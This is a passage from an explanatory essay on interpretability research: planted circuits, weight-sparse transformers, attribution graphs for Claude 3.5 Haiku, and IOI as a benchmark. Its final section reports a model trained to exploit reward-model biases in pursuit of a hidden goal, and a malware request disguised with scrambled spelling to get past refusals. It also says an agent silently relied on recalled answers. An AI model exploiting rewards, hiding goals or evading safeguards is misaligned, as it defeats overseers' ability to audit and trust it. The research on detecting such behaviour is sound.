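Adhikari, like Nanda and colleagues, had to discover how the toy models worked. Other researchers build the mechanism in, as with the compiled Tracr models or InterpBench, a set of networks trained to follow a chosen circuit. They can then see when a discovery method returns the wrong circuit. Comparison with a Tracr model's known circuit revealed the mismatch between zero and resample ablation, whereas a similar disagreement about IOI would have left open which circuit was right.

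Planted circuits can also expose errors in tools meant for much larger models. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce an MLP's computation using only a few active features at a time, and a cross-layer transcoder does this for several layers together. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a toy model that computes a known logical function. The transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output, so checking only the output would not reveal the error. The same error would be serious in IOI, because the explanation of that circuit is largely a chain of steps.

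Failure on a planted circuit is more informative than success. A method that cannot recover a simple known circuit is unlikely to be reliable on an unknown one, but a method that recovers it may still fail in a language model, where many other computations happen at once. Formal tests show this gap between planted circuits and language models, since the two compiled circuits passed and the circuits discovered in GPT-2 small did not.

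Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) try to narrow this gap in *Sparse Transformer* with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active fire at each token. In an automated test, these neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well (0.87 against 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5). Because each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors, the researchers could check whether other methods recover those vectors. A transcoder's closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true vectors, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs the MLP's output.

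This is a useful test on real sentences, although the researchers gave both methods the correct numbers of total and active neurons, which nobody would know for an ordinary model. The test also provides known parts but not a known circuit, so the researchers still had to search for the neurons that complete a sentence about a hungry boy with "eat". They found 11 that reproduced 95% of the model's probability for that word, but removing those neurons from the full model still left about 20% of the probability, so something else contributes too.

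### Training language models to have fewer connections

A third approach is to train a language model whose circuits are simple to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained such models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many of them.

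The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform it while every other part was fixed at its average value over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

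The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. An early MLP produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that records its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers included the MLPs when they traced this circuit, which no one has managed for IOI.

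Gao and colleagues made a more surprising prediction from their account of another circuit. The model decides whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is better evidence for a circuit than the sentences designed to mislead GPT-2 small, because the prediction depends on knowing how the model detects nesting. But the researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because those circuits looked simple, and the circuits for harder tasks were messier.

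Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still lists both problems as unsolved. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to reach the frontier, but they hope to build a series of them up to the ability of GPT-3 and use what they learn to interpret ordinary models.

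As a first step, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example worked less well. Both models had only four layers.

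In early 2026, a replication called *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but questioned whether those circuits show what the model does. In one test, the target was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

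Another test used a variant of IOI in which the model should continue a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name. The searches used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it was not relying on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 searches that met the target on the original sentences found circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender sentences.

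The replication attributes these failures to the search and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. It set the missing parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used averages instead, so their circuits may be more faithful. Still, small size and good performance on the chosen task were not enough to identify the right mechanism.

Two other studies of weight-sparse models give mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models on short logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. The two models' circuits seemed to share most of their top ten attention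 heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties in the ranking at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

### Which failures belong to which models

| | Trained toys | Planted circuits | GPT-2 small | Weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism known in advance | no | yes | no | no |
| Completeness | close to complete for modular addition | complete by design | partial, even for one task | close to complete for a few simple tasks, if the search is reliable |
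| Stability across training runs | measurable, and details vary | fixed by the designer | unknown, with one released model | little studied |
| Resemblance to large models | general architecture | general architecture | architecture and varied human text | architecture and code or simple stories, but very unusual weights |

Unlike small language models, toy models are trained on tasks that leave out the conditions that shape a language model's circuits. Adhikari's model can always reject the third name because its task includes no sentence where that would be wrong. In GPT-2 small, induction heads that continue repeated text also help to locate the subject, and head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score through a behavior that improves predictions on ordinary text. Training a toy model only on names doesn't reward such behaviors. Redundancy is a weaker argument for studying models trained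 on real text, because pizza networks, which are also toys, combine several imperfect copies of one algorithm too.

Nobody can check an explanation of GPT-2 small against a known correct one. Researchers can show that the IOI circuit is incomplete without being able to say what is missing, and they have no second training run to compare it with. Sparse training reduces the number of connections they must explain but doesn't identify which ones the model uses for a task.

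Small language models and algorithmic toys can both yield an explanation that passes its test but is still wrong or incomplete. Ablation did not show that a better formula existed for the modular-addition neurons, and high faithfulness did not show which influences cause GPT-2 small's errors. In both kinds of model, the mechanism can also change with the architecture, and researchers can disagree about whether two mechanisms are the same. Training on real text does not solve these problems, and toys have the advantage that researchers can test every input and train as many copies as they need.

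## What frontier-model research took from these circuits

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released five months earlier. They borrowed ideas from earlier circuit research, but their method explains what the MLPs do and takes attention as given. The IOI study had explained the roles of attention heads, such as name movers, and left out the MLPs.

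### Features instead of heads

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers acknowledge that earlier studies found interesting roles for whole heads and MLP blocks, but argue that such large components do many unrelated things in different texts. Single neurons are also unsuitable, because many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore used the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that stands in for the model's MLPs.

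Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *m* is

Σ *W*<sub>*k*→*m*</sub> *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, summed over all layers *k* up to *m*

where the matrix *W*<sub>*k*→*m*</sub> converts features of layer *k* into output at layer *m*. Training penalises errors in these estimates and also penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

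A stricter test is to replace all the MLPs with their estimates and let the model run. In an 18-layer research model, this left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of prompts. That figure excludes prompts that the intact model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

### How to build a graph for one prompt

The result of the method is an attribution graph, which describes how a model reached one output on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, introduce it with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Building the graph takes six steps:

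1. Run the model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns and the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Wherever the estimate differs from the real MLP output, add an "error node" that supplies the difference. The output now matches Haiku's exactly on this prompt.
3. For each active feature, calculate the contribution of every earlier feature, token and error node. With attention fixed, this is the source's activation multiplied by a constant, and the contributions add up to the feature's total input.
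4. Remove whatever has little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. Strengthen or suppress these groups in Haiku itself and check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

In this graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the score of "Austin". The "Dallas" features also raise that score directly. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Haiku output other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland made it output "Sacramento".

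The last step is essential because two models can give the same output for different reasons. In more general tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention, but errors grew over later layers. The case studies were a less strict test because the researchers usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

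Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successes, which are the cases they published, capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The one-quarter figure is a judgement about how often the method is useful, so it can't be compared with the 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit.

### What frozen attention hides

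Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku's graph shows that the first "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before. Work on induction heads had explained that step years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression here.

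The name task would probably have the same problem. A graph of GPT-2 small for the sentence about Mary and John could show that "Mary" in the sentence raises the score of "Mary" as the next word, but it would treat the name movers' attention as fixed. It would therefore mostly leave out the heads that detect the repetition and influence where the name movers attend, which are the central part of the published explanation.

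Multiple-choice questions cause similar trouble. When Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features active just after the label "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had explained more of the attention step in Chinchilla by examining individual heads.

Later in 2025, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues), a joint review by researchers at five organisations, mentioned a version of the method that accounts for attention. No one had yet reproduced that version on models with published weights.

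### Debts and resemblances

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues explicitly drew on the 2021 framework for transformer circuits when they separated where a head attends from what it writes, and four of the framework's co-authors also worked on the paper. But the framework came from work on toy language models with one or two layers. Ameisen and colleagues credit the logic of building a graph to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

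Frontier-model research has mostly drawn on GPT-2 small research for ways to test hypotheses about circuits. Ameisen and colleagues list activation patching and path patching among the most common ways to refine a hypothesis about a circuit. They also cite the formal tests by Shi and colleagues and the criticism of faithfulness scores by Miller and colleagues. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the copy-suppression paper, is one of their co-authors. None of this means that findings about a particular head or connection in GPT-2 small guided what they looked for in Haiku.

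Frontier-model research also moved away from averaging over many prompts to describe a single circuit for a whole task, since an attribution graph needs only one prompt. Nor does an attribution graph require a hypothesis in advance. The earlier work began with a contrast, such as the same sentence with a different name repeated, and choosing one requires some idea of what the model is computing.

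Both changes had drawbacks. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so even a function as simple as predicting one word was split among features. A name mover is much more general, because the same head copies almost any name.

Contrasting prompts also proved useful after all. A graph normally shows only active features, but sometimes it matters that a feature was inactive. In Haiku, the features that lead it to say it can't answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". They expect such pairs to be important in future circuit research.

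Other similarities don't show that frontier-model research drew on the GPT-2 small circuits. In the late layers of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that become active just before a likely token and lower its score, including one that does this to "Austin". They suspect that these features regulate confidence, as Wang and colleagues guessed about the negative name movers. However, copy suppression in head 10.7 works by attending to an earlier occurrence of the predicted token, and "Austin" does not appear in the prompt about Dallas, so the mechanism must be at least partly different.

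On almost every prompt studied, Haiku also used several mechanisms in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count a mechanism as real even if the model can produce the output without it. Backup heads had caused the same problem in GPT-2 small.

### Greater-than, traced again

The clearest direct comparison of old and new methods comes from Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The company's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and used it to study the greater-than task. They chose this task because the MLPs do most of the comparison, which suits the method. They built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year to see what the most influential features do.

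Many of the features are clearly relevant, but few compute "greater than" in general. The feature that contributes most to "18" promotes large numbers whatever the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings between about 10 and 30. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

The transcoder's features each do a narrower piece of the work than the neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied, and *The Circuits Research Landscape* attributes this at least partly to the pressure for sparsity during training. Goodfire also selected its features using a single start year, which favours features specialised for years near 11. The experiment therefore supports the finding that late MLPs make the comparison, but does not settle which description of their work is better. Since it used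 the same model as the original study, it also does not show whether newer models compare years this way.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* cites evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the clock algorithm found in toy models of modular addition. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show something like a lookup table, with features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The review warns that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features. It also says each graph describes a single run, so a graph can explain how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. For addition, an idea from toy models has guided research on real language models at least as clearly as anything from GPT-2 small has.

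### IOI as a benchmark

IOI has also been used more directly, as a test for new methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), includes 40,000 IOI examples and runs the task on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and an InterpBench model with a planted circuit. Its other tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but IOI is the only one it runs on GPT-2.

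The benchmark also has a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public examples, so a method can't do well on it just by fitting the public names. But this is a mild test of generalisation, because the kind of sentence stays the same, and circuits changed a lot when Rai and colleagues altered the sentence itself.

The fame of these circuits creates another problem when the method being tested is a language model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of a known circuit and asked it to explain what each one does. The agent could read attention patterns, convert internal activations into token scores and run activation patching on prompts it wrote itself. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published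 ones for six circuits, including IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small.

The agent did fairly well, as did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and had to answer in one pass. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed the types of head with their layer and head numbers. Its name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads match those of Wang and colleagues, but its list of duplicate token heads wrongly included head 1.4, which is not in the circuit, and head 2.2, which is a previous token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the task, so its judgments were not independent of the published answer either.

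This recall was easy to miss because, during its analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original terminology. Its explanations weren't perfect, even though it apparently knew the answers.

To test whether the agent was using the experimental evidence, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the good scores, because scores based only on memory wouldn't have fallen. But the stable performance at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or an ability to find the pattern in partly corrupted data. Rediscovering the IOI circuit therefore doesn't show that an agent could explain an unknown one.

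The published answers can be wrong too. Tigges and colleagues classified head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous token head. Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the preceding token only 42% of the time on 150 passages of ordinary text. An agent that disagreed with the label would lose marks, perhaps unfairly.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test a grouping of attention heads without a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately swap those that determine what the heads write, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them in the same group.

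The test used 18 heads from the IOI circuit, leaving out the eight backup heads. On a measure of grouping quality that runs from −1 to 1, Wang and colleagues' groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. The published grouping is far from perfect by this measure, but it captures real similarities between heads, and the test showed this without using the original descriptions.

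### Circuit evidence in safety assessments

Lindsey and colleagues also tried attribution graphs on a safety problem. They examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Features representing these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest auditing other models by looking for features tied to the assistant in this way.

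The graph alone would have understated the role of the bias features. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer in the graph, yet suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". The researchers also knew which hidden goal they were looking for, which someone auditing a new model would not.

This evidence comes from features and interventions in the model being studied, so it does not rely on any circuit in GPT-2 small. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not rely on one either.

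The method provides much weaker evidence that a model is safe. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, and that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion of the model.
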